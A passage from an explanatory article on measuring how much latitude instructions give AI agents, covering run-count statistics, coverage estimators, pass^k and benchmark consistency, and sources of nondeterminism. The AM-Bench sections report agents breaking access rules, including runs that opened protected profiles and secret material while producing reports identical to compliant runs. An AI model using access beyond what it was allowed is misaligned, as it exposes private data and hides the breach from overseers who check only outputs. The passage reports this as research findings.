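All these figures describe the runs that happened. Ten runs are more likely than not to miss an execution that the agent chooses 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the operator needs enough runs that $0.95^n \le 0.05$, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

or 59 runs. For an execution with a probability of 1% the answer is 299, and for rare executions in general it is about 3 divided by the probability. The calculation also works backwards. If ten runs never show a particular execution, its probability could still be as high as 26% at the same level of confidence ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$).

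Repeated runs miss more of the alternatives when there are many of them. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the probability that one of $K$ equally likely types stays unseen after $n$ draws as $(1 - 1/K)^n$. Over ten runs, an agent that chose evenly among the 24 combinations of destination, compression setting and treatment of the originals would miss each one with a probability of 0.65, so the runs would show only about eight of them. *The Statistical Compass* warns that it is easy to assume unseen types don't exist.

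### Estimating what is missing from what is rare

The runs contain some evidence about which kinds of execution they missed, and Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to use such evidence during their codebreaking work in the Second World War. If we remove one of the ten log-file runs at random, its kind of execution is missing from the other nine only if it was a singleton, a kind that occurred once. Two of the ten runs are singletons, so a further run should show a new kind about 20% of the time.

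In symbols, kind $i$ is a singleton with probability $n q_i (1-q_i)^{n-1}$. If $f_1$ is the number of singletons, then the probability that run $n$ shows a kind absent from the first $n-1$ is

$$\sum_i q_i (1-q_i)^{n-1} = \frac{E[f_1]}{n}$$

Using the observed number of singletons in place of the expected number gives the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, $f_1/n = 0.2$. The estimated coverage, the share of the agent's behavior that belongs to kinds already seen, is therefore 0.8. Strictly, $f_1/n$ estimates the missing mass after nine runs, so it is slightly too high for ten. *On species richness and rarefaction* gives a refinement that also uses $f_2$, the number of kinds seen twice, and raises the estimated coverage to 0.82.

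Estimating the number of kinds from coverage requires a stronger assumption. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, divide the observed number by the coverage, which gives $4/0.8 = 5$. This assumes that 80% of the probability corresponds to 80% of the kinds, which is true only if the unseen kinds are on average as common as the seen ones. If the missing 20% consists of twenty kinds with a probability of 1% each, there are 24 kinds in total.

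Anne Chao's estimate, known as Chao1, compares the kinds seen once with those seen twice. Suppose that the number of times each kind occurs follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$. A kind is then $\lambda$ times as likely to occur once as not at all, and $\lambda/2$ times as likely to occur twice as once. Putting the counts in place of the probabilities gives $f_1/f_0 = 2f_2/f_1$, where $f_0$ is the number of unseen kinds, and so

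$$f_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

With two singletons and one kind seen twice, the formula predicts two unseen kinds, for a total of six. The log-file kinds don't share one $\lambda$, since one occurred six times and two occurred once. But Chao proved that even when $\lambda$ differs between kinds, the formula gives a lower bound as the sample grows. Ten runs are far from that limit, so the true total could well be less than six. A small-sample factor that Chiu and Chao include lowers the estimate to 5.8, and a bias-corrected version that Schmitz and Rahmann list gives 4.5.

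Both methods assume independent draws from an unchanging distribution. This assumption fails if the agent keeps notes from one run to the next or the provider updates the model partway through. Chao1 and the coverage-based total also assume a finite number of kinds. Lee and Böhme (2024) show in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that estimates must trade bias against variance even when the draws are independent. Their estimate of missing mass had almost no bias, but its variance was too high for practical use.

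Noise is the main problem with ten runs. If one of the two runs that moved the logs had done something new instead, the counts would be 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The estimated total would rise to 8.3 from coverage and 11 from the version of Chao1 for samples where no kind occurs exactly twice. If one of the singletons had joined the majority, the estimates would be 3.3 and 3.5. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for the Good–Turing estimate. With ten draws, its 95% margin of error is 1.7, which is useless for a probability because probabilities only range from 0 to 1. Guaranteeing a margin of 0.1 takes about 2,600 draws, though this is a worst-case bound and typical errors are smaller.

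Mistakes especially distort the estimated total because they tend to be singletons. Chiu and Chao address the same problem in microbiology, where DNA sequencing errors create species that don't exist, and singletons can make up more than 60% of the apparent species in a sample. If the log-file run that made copies was a mistake and the operator drops it, the coverage estimate of the total falls to 3.4 and the Chao1 estimate falls to 3.5.

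An equivalence rule that is too fine has a similar effect. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) calls its curves of missing mass upper bounds on novelty where the grouping leaves paraphrases separate, since that inflates the number of singletons. Under the four rules from the log-file example, the same ten runs give very different results:

| What has to match | Group sizes | Entropy (bits) | Effective number, from entropy | Effective number, from squares | Coverage | Total, from coverage | Total, Chao1 |
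|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact commands | ten groups of 1 | 3.32 | 10 | 10 | 0 | undefined | 55 |
| Which files, and what the agent does with them | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 1.57 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 5 | 6 |
| The operation alone | 7, 2, 1 | 1.16 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Whether the originals stay in the old place | 9, 1 | 0.47 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2 |

Entropy also needs a correction, because unseen kinds add nothing to the sum. The Chao–Shen method multiplies each kind's share by the coverage, then divides its term in the sum by the probability that the kind would appear at least once in ten runs. This division gives more weight to the rare kinds that did appear, to compensate for those that didn't. For the log-file step, the correction raises the entropy from 1.57 to 2.05 bits, which corresponds to 4.1 equally common kinds.

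### Tests on language models

Several groups have tried these estimators on language models' answers, treating each meaning as a kind. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) questioned five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and counted two answers as the same if each entailed the other. Because the true entropy over a model's meanings is unknown, they used an estimate from 100 answers, weighted by the model's own probabilities, as their reference. They then measured how close estimates from ten answers came to it.

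The uncorrected entropy had the largest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The Chao–Shen correction reduced the error every time, and the paper's hybrid estimator reduced it further. For Mistral 7B on biomedical questions, the mean squared error was 2.04 without correction, 1.31 with Chao–Shen and 0.73 with the hybrid. The hybrid takes the larger of two estimates of the number of meanings, one from Good–Turing coverage and one from how strongly the answers entail each other, so it still works when all ten answers differ. But it can greatly overestimate the entropy, as it did on three questions where a very rare second answer appeared among the first ten and the estimate was about ten times the reference value.

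McCabe and colleagues also calculated how many meanings there must be before ten sampled answers are too few. If the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on, ten answers will miss one meaning on average once there are five meanings.

Simulations allow a stricter test because the true distribution is known. In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) drew ten items from each of 72 known distributions with 2 to 50 classes. Their new estimator cut the error in entropy to about a third of its uncorrected size when the classes were equally common and outnumbered the draws, but the gain was small when there were no more classes than draws. They also cite a theoretical result on how many samples it takes to estimate the number of classes reliably. For ten samples they put the limit at 35 classes, which a vague step with a few missing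 details can easily exceed.

A follow-up paper, *Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), drew 100 answers per question from four language models and tried to predict the number of distinct meanings among them from subsamples. Its estimator, SHADE, combines coverage with a measure of how the answers cluster by entailment.

| Average error in the number of meanings | 5 answers | 10 answers | 50 answers |
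|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the meanings seen | 4.18 | 3.65 | 1.54 |
| Good–Turing | 3.66 | 3.30 | 1.43 |
| SHADE | 2.86 | 3.01 | 1.14 |

The corrections help, but with ten answers even the best is off by three meanings on average. The reference is also imperfect, because an estimator would score worse for correctly predicting meanings that appear only after the first hundred answers.

It seems easier to predict how many new meanings the next few runs will produce than how many exist in total. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example in which a model answers a question about oil producers 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which appear only once. They assume that 21 more meanings exist, each with a 1% chance of appearing in any given answer, so the missing mass (the total probability of unseen meanings) is 0.21.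 Good–Turing estimates it at 0.20. A related formula by Good and Toulmin predicts 1.00 new meanings in five more answers, close to the expected 1.03. But Chao1 predicts only 2.25 unseen meanings in total, far fewer than the actual 21. Vipulanandan and colleagues also propose a correction that pulls fragile estimates of missing mass toward 0.5. Here it improves the estimate slightly, to 0.204, but it would have made the estimate worse if the true value had been below 0.20.

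Larger samples don't remove the problem if the extrapolation grows with them. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked nine models 1,000 times each to name a use for language models, and again to invent a dream job. They then estimated how many different answers would appear in 100 times as many further queries. Most models had given about 23% of the estimated total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had named 696 uses out of an estimated 3,013. On a separate task, listing mathematical theorems, Li and colleagues hid part of the data and predicted it closely, but the hidden part was at most three times the size of the visible part, so the test is weak support for extrapolating by a factor of 100. The percentages may also be similar partly because the estimator, at that range, adds a nearly fixed number of unseen answers for each singleton.

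### Executions the agent never chooses

If all ten log-file runs had matched, the entropy would be 0, and the coverage and both estimates of the total would be 1, whether the wording permitted one execution or fifty. All the estimators extrapolate from rare executions to rarer ones, so they estimate the number of kinds that this executor would eventually produce. A permitted execution with probability zero under $q$ never appears, even as a singleton, so it doesn't affect the counts.

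Some outcomes have a probability of exactly zero. Nucleus sampling, a common setting, restricts the model at each token to the most likely candidates that together reach a set probability, such as 0.9, and rules out the rest. Li and colleagues found more theorems, and estimated a higher total, when they turned it off and raised the temperature. For an operator limited to a hundred runs, a probability of one in a million is also effectively zero.

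McCabe and colleagues' data include a direct comparison of how many correct answers a question has and how many different answers a model gives. They compiled 131 questions with more than one correct answer, such as "Name a piece of classical music composed by Ludwig van Beethoven", which has hundreds. GPT-4o mini answered each question 100 times, and a person grouped the answers by meaning. Across questions, the number of different answers the model gave had little correlation with the number of correct answers.

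## What pass^k measures and what it leaves out

The counts and entropies in the previous section group runs by what the agent did. Agent benchmarks usually record only whether each run succeeded. A common statistic for repeated runs is pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed. It is an unreliable measure of latitude because it depends on how good the agent is and on what the checker accepts. Runs can all succeed while doing different things, so pass^k can stay the same even when the wording allows more choices.

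### From τ-bench to an estimator

Yao, Shinn, Razavi and Narasimhan introduced pass^k in June 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. The measure suits customer service, where the same kind of request arrives many times and each failure affects another customer. According to Thrift's summary of the paper, *τ-bench* (2026), GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of the time, succeeded on 60.4% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^4 was only 38.3%.

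Suppose that $s$ of $n$ runs of a task succeed. Raising the success rate $s/n$ to the power $k$ gives an estimate of pass^k that is too high on average. The usual estimator is instead the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 8 of 10 runs succeed, the pass^3 estimate is $56/120 \approx 0.47$, while $0.8^3$ is 0.51. The pass^k estimator is unbiased because $k$ independent runs all succeed with probability $p^k$, where $p$ is the true success rate, and the formula averages over all groups of $k$ runs.

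The older measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds. It suits work where somebody can try several times and keep the best result, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, give its estimator alongside the one above:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

In the example, only two runs failed, so any three runs include a success and pass@3 is 1. When an agent sometimes succeeds at a task and sometimes fails, pass@k rises toward 1 as k grows, while pass^k falls toward 0.

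The gap between the two is the probability that k runs have mixed results. For three runs,

$$\text{pass@}3 - \text{pass}^3 = 1 - (1-p)^3 - p^3 = 3p(1-p)$$

This gap is 0 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and it reaches its maximum of 0.75 when the agent succeeds half the time. For two runs the gap is $2p(1-p)$, the chance that one succeeds and the other fails. The gap is therefore a measure of spread like those in the previous section, but its equivalence rule allows only two kinds of execution, success and failure.

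Benchmarks report averages over many tasks, which hide differences in how reliably an agent solves each one. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, notes that pass^k equals the single-run success rate to the power k if runs are independent, and attributes deviations to coupling between runs. That equality holds for a single task. Averaged over tasks of unequal difficulty, pass^k is higher than the average success rate to the power k, even when the runs are independent. GPT-4o's retail result shows how large the effect can be. Its single-run success rate was 0.604, and $0.604^4$ is 0.13, but its reported pass^4 was 0.383. The agent must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. Huang and colleagues give an extreme case, in which an agent that succeeds once in three runs on every task has the same average as one that always succeeds on a third of the tasks, but pass^3 is 0 for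 the first and 1/3 for the second.

### A narrow or wide step, a capable or weak executor

Two steps illustrate how pass^k relates to latitude: a narrow one, "Delete the file /tmp/build.lock", and a wide one, "Archive the old log files on the staging server". Suppose a capable agent never makes a mistake on either step, and a weak one fails four runs in ten on each. The checker accepts every execution the wording permits, including all four kinds in the log-file example.

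| Step | Executor | Successes in 10 runs | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Capable | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrow | Weak | 6 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| Wide | Capable | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Wide | Weak | 6 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

The scores change with the agent but not with the step. The capable agent scores 1 on the log-file step even though it archived the logs in four different ways. Real agents won't be equally error-prone on both steps. A weak agent might do better on the step with more latitude because more executions count as a success, or worse because it has more to decide.

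Suppose the checker accepts only one version of the log-file step, in which the agent compresses everything older than 30 days and deletes the originals. Six of the capable agent's ten runs pass, and its pass^3 falls to 0.17, the same as the weak agent's on the narrow step. An operator who sees only this number can't tell whether to rewrite the step or replace the agent. The Terminal-Bench tests that expected a script at an unstated path had the same problem.

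An operator can still learn something about latitude from success rates by scoring the same runs with both checkers. All ten runs pass the lenient checker and six pass the strict one, so 40% of the runs carried out the step in a permitted way other than the chosen one. But this comparison doesn't show that those four runs used three different ways.

### Outcome and trajectory consistency

The Princeton study of agent reliability separates whether runs end alike from whether they take similar paths. Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as the average, over all tasks, of

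$$1 - 4\hat p\,(1 - \hat p)$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of a task's runs that succeed. With their five runs per task, a task scores 1 if all five runs have the same result, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if the split is three to two. Five failures count as much as five successes. With so few runs the score is also somewhat flattering. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time has a true consistency of 0, but chance agreement among five runs gives it 0.2 on average.

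Two further metrics compare the paths, or trajectories, that runs take. One uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how often each type of action occurs in two runs. It is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when the runs share no action types. The other compares the order of the actions by edit distance, much like Yagubyan's tool sequence similarity. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the average over all pairs of runs from 1, so higher scores mean more similar paths. Where a model allowed it, they also set the sampling temperature to zero, so that any remaining variation between runs came from other sources.

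The following results come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. The newest models in the study date from mid-2026, so they are no longer the strongest.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Same types of action | Same order of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
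| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, is almost as consistent in its outcomes as GPT-5.2, although it succeeds a third as often. It mostly fails the same tasks each time. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages over τ-bench and the general assistant benchmark GAIA, the least accurate of the 15 agents (16.7%) is more consistent than one with 50.3% accuracy, scoring 0.80 for outcome consistency compared with 0.55.

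The trajectory metrics come closer to measuring latitude because they record some of what the agent did, and two successful runs can differ on them. But they can't distinguish a choice that the task leaves open from erratic planning. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task. If so, some of the larger models' inconsistency reflects latitude in the tasks that the smaller models lack the skill to use.

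### The airline tasks before and after cleaning

Faulty tasks complicate all of these scores. Of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, 24 have known problems with grading or specification, including wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the airline's policy, ambiguous or underspecified descriptions, and flights on dates that have already passed. Princeton University's *Benchmark* dashboard covers all 50 original tasks, and a second Princeton dashboard covers the 26 clean ones.

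Both dashboards show an older set of 13 agents and use an outcome formula that the researchers later corrected. The old formula divided an estimate of the variance that was 5/4 of the observed one by the observed variance itself, and subtracted the result from 1. Unless all five runs agreed, this gave a negative number, which the formula replaced with 0. The old score is therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same result, or 1 minus the gap between pass@5 and pass^5. That makes it a poor smooth scale but a perfectly usable measure for this comparison. Averaging the 13 agents on each dashboard gives:

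| | Original 50 tasks | Clean 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| Tasks on which all five runs agreed | 52% | 52% |
| Same types of action | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Same order of actions | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Accuracy is almost 18 points higher on the clean tasks, but the agents as a group are no more consistent there, although individual agents do change. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* lists an outcome score of 0.440, which means that this agent's runs agreed on 22 of the 50 tasks. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 0.538, or 14 of 26. The agent's actions were, if anything, slightly less consistent on the clean tasks, with scores of 0.845 against 0.853 for types of actions and 0.731 against 0.759 for their order.

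The averages probably stay flat because the faults affect agreement between runs in different ways. A wrong answer key can turn five successes into five failures, and a request for a flight last year fails every time, so the runs still agree in both cases. An ambiguous description may split the runs between a reading that matches the key and one that doesn't. Because the cleaning removed all these faults together, the effect of ambiguity alone can't be determined from the two dashboards.

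### AM-Bench

AM-Bench, which Huang and colleagues released in October 2026, varies the information in a task while keeping the checker fixed. They adapted 48 tasks, 28 from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 20 from Harness-Bench, and gave each one its own tools and access rules. Each task has a fully specified version and six others, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. "Context" covers details such as which files or sources to use. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the variants, and the researchers reviewed them.

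Five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) ran in each of four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). Three runs per setting gave $48 \times 7 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 = 20{,}160$ runs, each with a 300-second limit.

Huang and colleagues score completion and compliance separately. A run is complete if it produces the required result through the required steps, and compliant if it respects the task's restrictions. Success requires both. In all seven conditions, the checkers judge runs against the fully specified task, including requirements the agent was never given.

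All figures in the table are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points.

| Condition | Completion | Compliance | Success | pass@3 | pass^3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | 85.0 | 67.0 | 18.0 |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 39.7 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 23.8 | 3.4 | 20.4 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 42.9 | 14.2 | 28.7 |
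| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 34.3 | 7.2 | 27.1 |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 43.3 | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Missing constraint | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Here pass@3 and pass^3 measure success, so the gap between them is the share of settings in which one or two of the three runs succeeded. Fully specified tasks have a gap of 18 points, which gives an idea of how much results vary without deliberate vagueness. An ambiguous goal widens the gap by about 11 points.

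The gap in the last column depends on the success rate as well as on latitude. The gap for a missing goal is hardly larger than the gap for a full specification, partly because success was rare. With an average success rate of 12.5%, the gap can't be expected to exceed $3 \times 0.125 \times 0.875$, or about 33 points, and it reaches 62% of that maximum. The same calculation gives 51% for an ambiguous goal, 33% for a full specification and 30% for an ambiguous constraint. Adjusting for the success rate thus moves the missing goal from the middle to the top in a ranking by gap size.

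The adjustment doesn't change what the checkers count as failure, which is the main problem. One fully specified task is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with an ambiguous goal reads "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." A word count or a short description would satisfy that wording, but the checker accepts only the number of lines. If three runs submit three different summaries and none is a line count, all three fail and their scores agree perfectly.

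Asking what the user wants also counts against the agent. The agents asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs with a missing goal, but nobody answered, and about 95% of those runs failed. An agent that always asks is consistent, and arguably right to ask when the request has no goal, but its pass^3 is 0. Huang and colleagues estimate that if the agent had performed as it usually does on the fully specified task after every question, success with a missing goal would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%.

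The gap also depends on which agent and model carry out the task, even though all of them received the same requests and so had the same latitude. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, the gap is 26.4 points for Codex and 16.0 for NullClaw. Among the models, it ranges from 13.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28.9 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

### The zero for a missing constraint

All 2,880 runs with a missing constraint failed, so pass@3 and pass^3 are both 0. In 77.5% of the runs, the agent finished the task but broke the restriction that had been removed from the request. In another 17.8%, it broke the restriction without finishing, and in the remaining 4.7% it complied but didn't finish. The two scores agree perfectly even though removing a prohibition makes a request more permissive. The shorter request permits runs that open the restricted material, which the full request rules out.

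A checker that followed the shorter request would ignore the missing restriction and score roughly completion alone. On completion, at least one of three runs passed in 86.7% of settings, and all three passed in 67.0%. The success rates on the fully specified tasks were almost the same, at 85.0% and 67.0%, although the agents had less freedom there. For the same runs, the gap between the two rates is therefore about 20 points with this checker and 0 with the other, and neither gap shows that the shorter request permits more.

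The zero also exaggerates the effect of simply forgetting to state a constraint, because some of the prompts encouraged the extra access. In a meeting-scheduling task, the full request forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets. The version without that constraint tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". Huang and colleagues also changed the tools' descriptions. The full version warns that the readiness profile exposes private information and isn't needed, while the other just offers "the readiness profile for this task". Few agents were likely to decline, because this version, as the researchers point out, both removes the prohibition and encourages the agent to look.

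An ambiguous constraint is more informative. In the same scheduling task, that version forbids "clearly credential-bearing or secret material" and leaves the agent to decide whether the readiness profile counts. The success gap is only 1.8 points larger than with a full specification, but the compliance gap grows from 2.4 points (99.6% minus 97.2%) to 18.9 (55.6% minus 36.7%). The compliance check records whether the agent opened the restricted material, which is the choice the wording left open. A pass or fail score can therefore reveal a fork if the check targets only that fork, but somebody has to know where the fork is before writing the check.

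### Twelve identical reports

Even a check on the finished work can miss such a choice. In one AM-Bench task, the agent analyzes a website's access logs and writes a report. DeepSeek V4 Pro did this three times in Codex and three times in NanoBot with the full specification, then the same number of times with an ambiguous constraint. All twelve reports were byte-for-byte identical.

However, the agents had not read the same data. With the ambiguous constraint, all three Codex runs and one of the three NanoBot runs broke the access rules. In one Codex run, the agent opened a retention profile and a security-debugging packet, which returned internal metadata and secret material. One NanoBot run produced the same report using only the five core tools and local files. One Codex run broke the rules even with the full specification, bringing the total to five of the twelve runs.

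Grading the report alone would give a pass^k of 1 for any k up to 12, and sorting the runs by their finished files would put them all in one group. Only the log of tool calls shows that some runs read the secrets and others did not.

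## Why runs differ even when the wording is exact

Even the step "Delete the file /tmp/build.lock" can end differently across ten runs. The agent might delete the file in eight, stop to ask for confirmation in one, and leave the file alone in another because it notices a build in progress. The wording leaves almost nothing open, so these differences must have other sources. Hydari and Iqbal sort the possible sources by where they enter: the choice of tokens, the computation behind that choice, the context that the harness assembles, the harness's handling of commands and retries, and the environment's responses. The same sources also affect runs of a vague step, so some of the variation in those runs is not due to latitude.

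### Token sampling

A language model gives each candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the decoder turns the scores into probabilities with a setting called the temperature, $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a customer-support agent choosing between looking up an order (scored 2.5), escalating the case (1.35), asking for clarification (1.0) and denying the request (−1.0). The agent looks up the order 87% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2. The entropy of this choice rises from 0.7 bits at the lowest temperature to 1.8 bits at the highest, although the customer's message is the same.

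The temperature an operator sets may not be the one the service applies. Mehta ran Gemini 3 Pro at 0.7 and got the same sequence of actions in more than 99% of runs. The service did not fully apply the temperature until Mehta also set the nucleus sampling cutoff to 0.95. Ten runs then produced an average of 3.2 different sequences. Someone measuring latitude with the first configuration would have concluded that nearly every instruction was exact.

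Fixing the random seed makes the sampling repeatable, but ten runs with the same seed are little more than one run copied ten times. A fixed seed is more useful as a diagnostic, because any remaining differences must come from something other than sampling.

### Temperature zero

Hosted models still give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, where the decoder takes the highest-scoring token and draws nothing at random. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the main cause is variation in batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. Servers split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, and graphics processors round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum affects its value. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.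 The usual explanation also involves rounding, but attributes the changes in order to parallel calculations finishing at different times, which the lab argued is rarely the cause. A passage quoted by Willison (2025) adds that batch size has the same effect on other kinds of processor.

Thinking Machines Lab addressed this with batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A thousand runs of one prompt gave 80 different completions with standard serving but only one with the new routines. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 62%. SGLang's developers built on the routines in their program for serving models and reduced the slowdown to about 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

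Later researchers have disputed the proposed fix more than the explanation behind it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that batch-invariant routines slow down every request in a batch even if only one needs a repeatable answer. In one test, a single such request among eleven cut the server's output from 931 to 415 tokens per second. The *LLM-42* system instead generates tokens with the fast routines, rechecks them in fixed-size windows, and redoes any that don't match. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast routines but fixes the values that the server uses to choose among them. For two models, this took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. An operator who hosts a model can therefore remove this source of variation with little slowdown, but a customer of a hosted service usually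 can't.

Server load tends to have a small effect on a single answer. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a standard SGLang server, the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%) changed. A larger batch doesn't necessarily make a difference more likely. In a small test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a prompt's output changed at the 58th token in a batch of 8 but didn't change in batches of 32 and 128.

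Small differences matter more to agents because each model call builds on the ones before. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests alone and then again on a busy server. The two outputs usually agreed for hundreds of tokens, but had almost nothing in common after the first difference. Comparing token by token exaggerates this, since one extra word shifts everything after it. If every call had a 2.5% chance of going differently, an agent making 50 calls would have a 72% chance of at least one of them differing ($1 - 0.975^{50}$).

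Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the largest test on agents, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, running each setting ten times on 500 coding tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a single setting, the success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce this variation. They report that it sometimes increased it, for example from a standard deviation of 0.7 points to 1.2 for Qwen3-32B in one harness, but a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter, so the data support only the first claim. Mehta's agents had simpler tasks and varied less. Over five runs at temperature zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro always repeated the same sequence of actions, while Llama 3.1 70B still produced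 2.3 different sequences on average.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change how well an agent works. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' harnesses, it cut DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. An operator who does this to reduce noise may in effect be measuring a different executor.

Numerical noise is also hard to separate from latitude because both tend to affect the same tokens. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), numerical differences barely affect tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and matter most between 0.2 and 0.8. In that middle range, the probability is split between several options, and a vague word in the step, such as "old", is a likely cause. The same step run at temperature zero might therefore use a cutoff of 30 days on a quiet server and 90 days on a busy one. But the probability can be split just as evenly between two names for the archive,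 where the choice doesn't matter.

### The environment and the harness

When ten runs use a live server, the server changes between them. New logs appear, a file passes its thirtieth day at midnight, and a network request that worked at noon times out at one. The runs can also affect one another. Mehta points out that runs are no longer independent if they share a database that earlier runs have modified. In the log-file example, the old logs would already be gone when a second run started on the same server. Yagubyan's simulated tools avoid these problems, but only for tasks simple enough to simulate.

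The harness also adds variation. It may retrieve different documents for the same request, retry a malformed command, or cut off a slow one. Many harnesses also summarize long conversations to save space, and a summary can omit a detail that would have determined a later choice. Bjarnason and colleagues used harnesses that keep the whole conversation, so their figures exclude this effect.

Operators can't control some of the conditions their agents run under. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each, with the same data, prompt, computing budget and type of machine. They also fixed the agent versions and model names, but the hosting service's build, load and routing could still change without notice. They conclude that no team using a hosted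 model can hold those three conditions constant.

### How much of the variation is noise

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, measured how much of the variation in agents' scores comes from repeating a setup and how much from changing it. In each of four tasks, an agent had to write its own code to use published specialist models, such as one that uses images to estimate how far away galaxies are. They varied how much the agent was told, whether it reasoned between steps, how firmly the prompt asked it to check its work, how much time it had, and which model it used. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on each task, for a total of 8,640 runs.

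On three of the tasks the specialist was better than the agent's own model. There they scored each run by how much of the gap it closed:

$$\mathcal{G} = \frac{\mathcal{S} - \mathcal{B}}{\mathcal{R} - \mathcal{B}}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the agent's score, $\mathcal{B}$ the score of its model alone, and $\mathcal{R}$ the specialist's score. Among completed runs that clearly beat a trivial answer, about 54% of the variance in $\mathcal{G}$ was between runs of the same configuration. Including failed attempts raises this to about 61%.

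The 54% depends on which configurations the researchers chose, so it doesn't apply to all agents. Varying the information given to the agent, from the task description alone to a full recipe, moved the average score by 1.5 to 1.9 times the standard deviation within a configuration. Asking the agent to check its work moved the score by only about 0.1. If the researchers had varied only that request, nearly all of the variance would have been between identical runs.

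Part of the 54% reflects latitude in the instructions rather than noise. The goal of each task is exact, but without the recipe the agent has to choose a method, so two runs that prepare the images differently may both be following the instruction. The flight-delay study has the same problem. Its standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 on a measure of predictive accuracy from 0 to 1, more than the gap of 0.0095 between the best and worst of the six pairings. Rerunning a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so the variation came from differences in the programs the agents wrote. The task let them change almost anything in the training code, so some of those differences were choices that the instructions left to them.

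### When spread means that a task is hard

An agent that doesn't know how to do a task tries different things, and the resulting variation looks much like latitude. Mehta's study shows how strong this effect can be. It uses factual questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining information from two articles and has one reference answer. Across the 8,000 runs, Mehta compared questions where a model used at most two different sequences of actions with questions where it used at least four.

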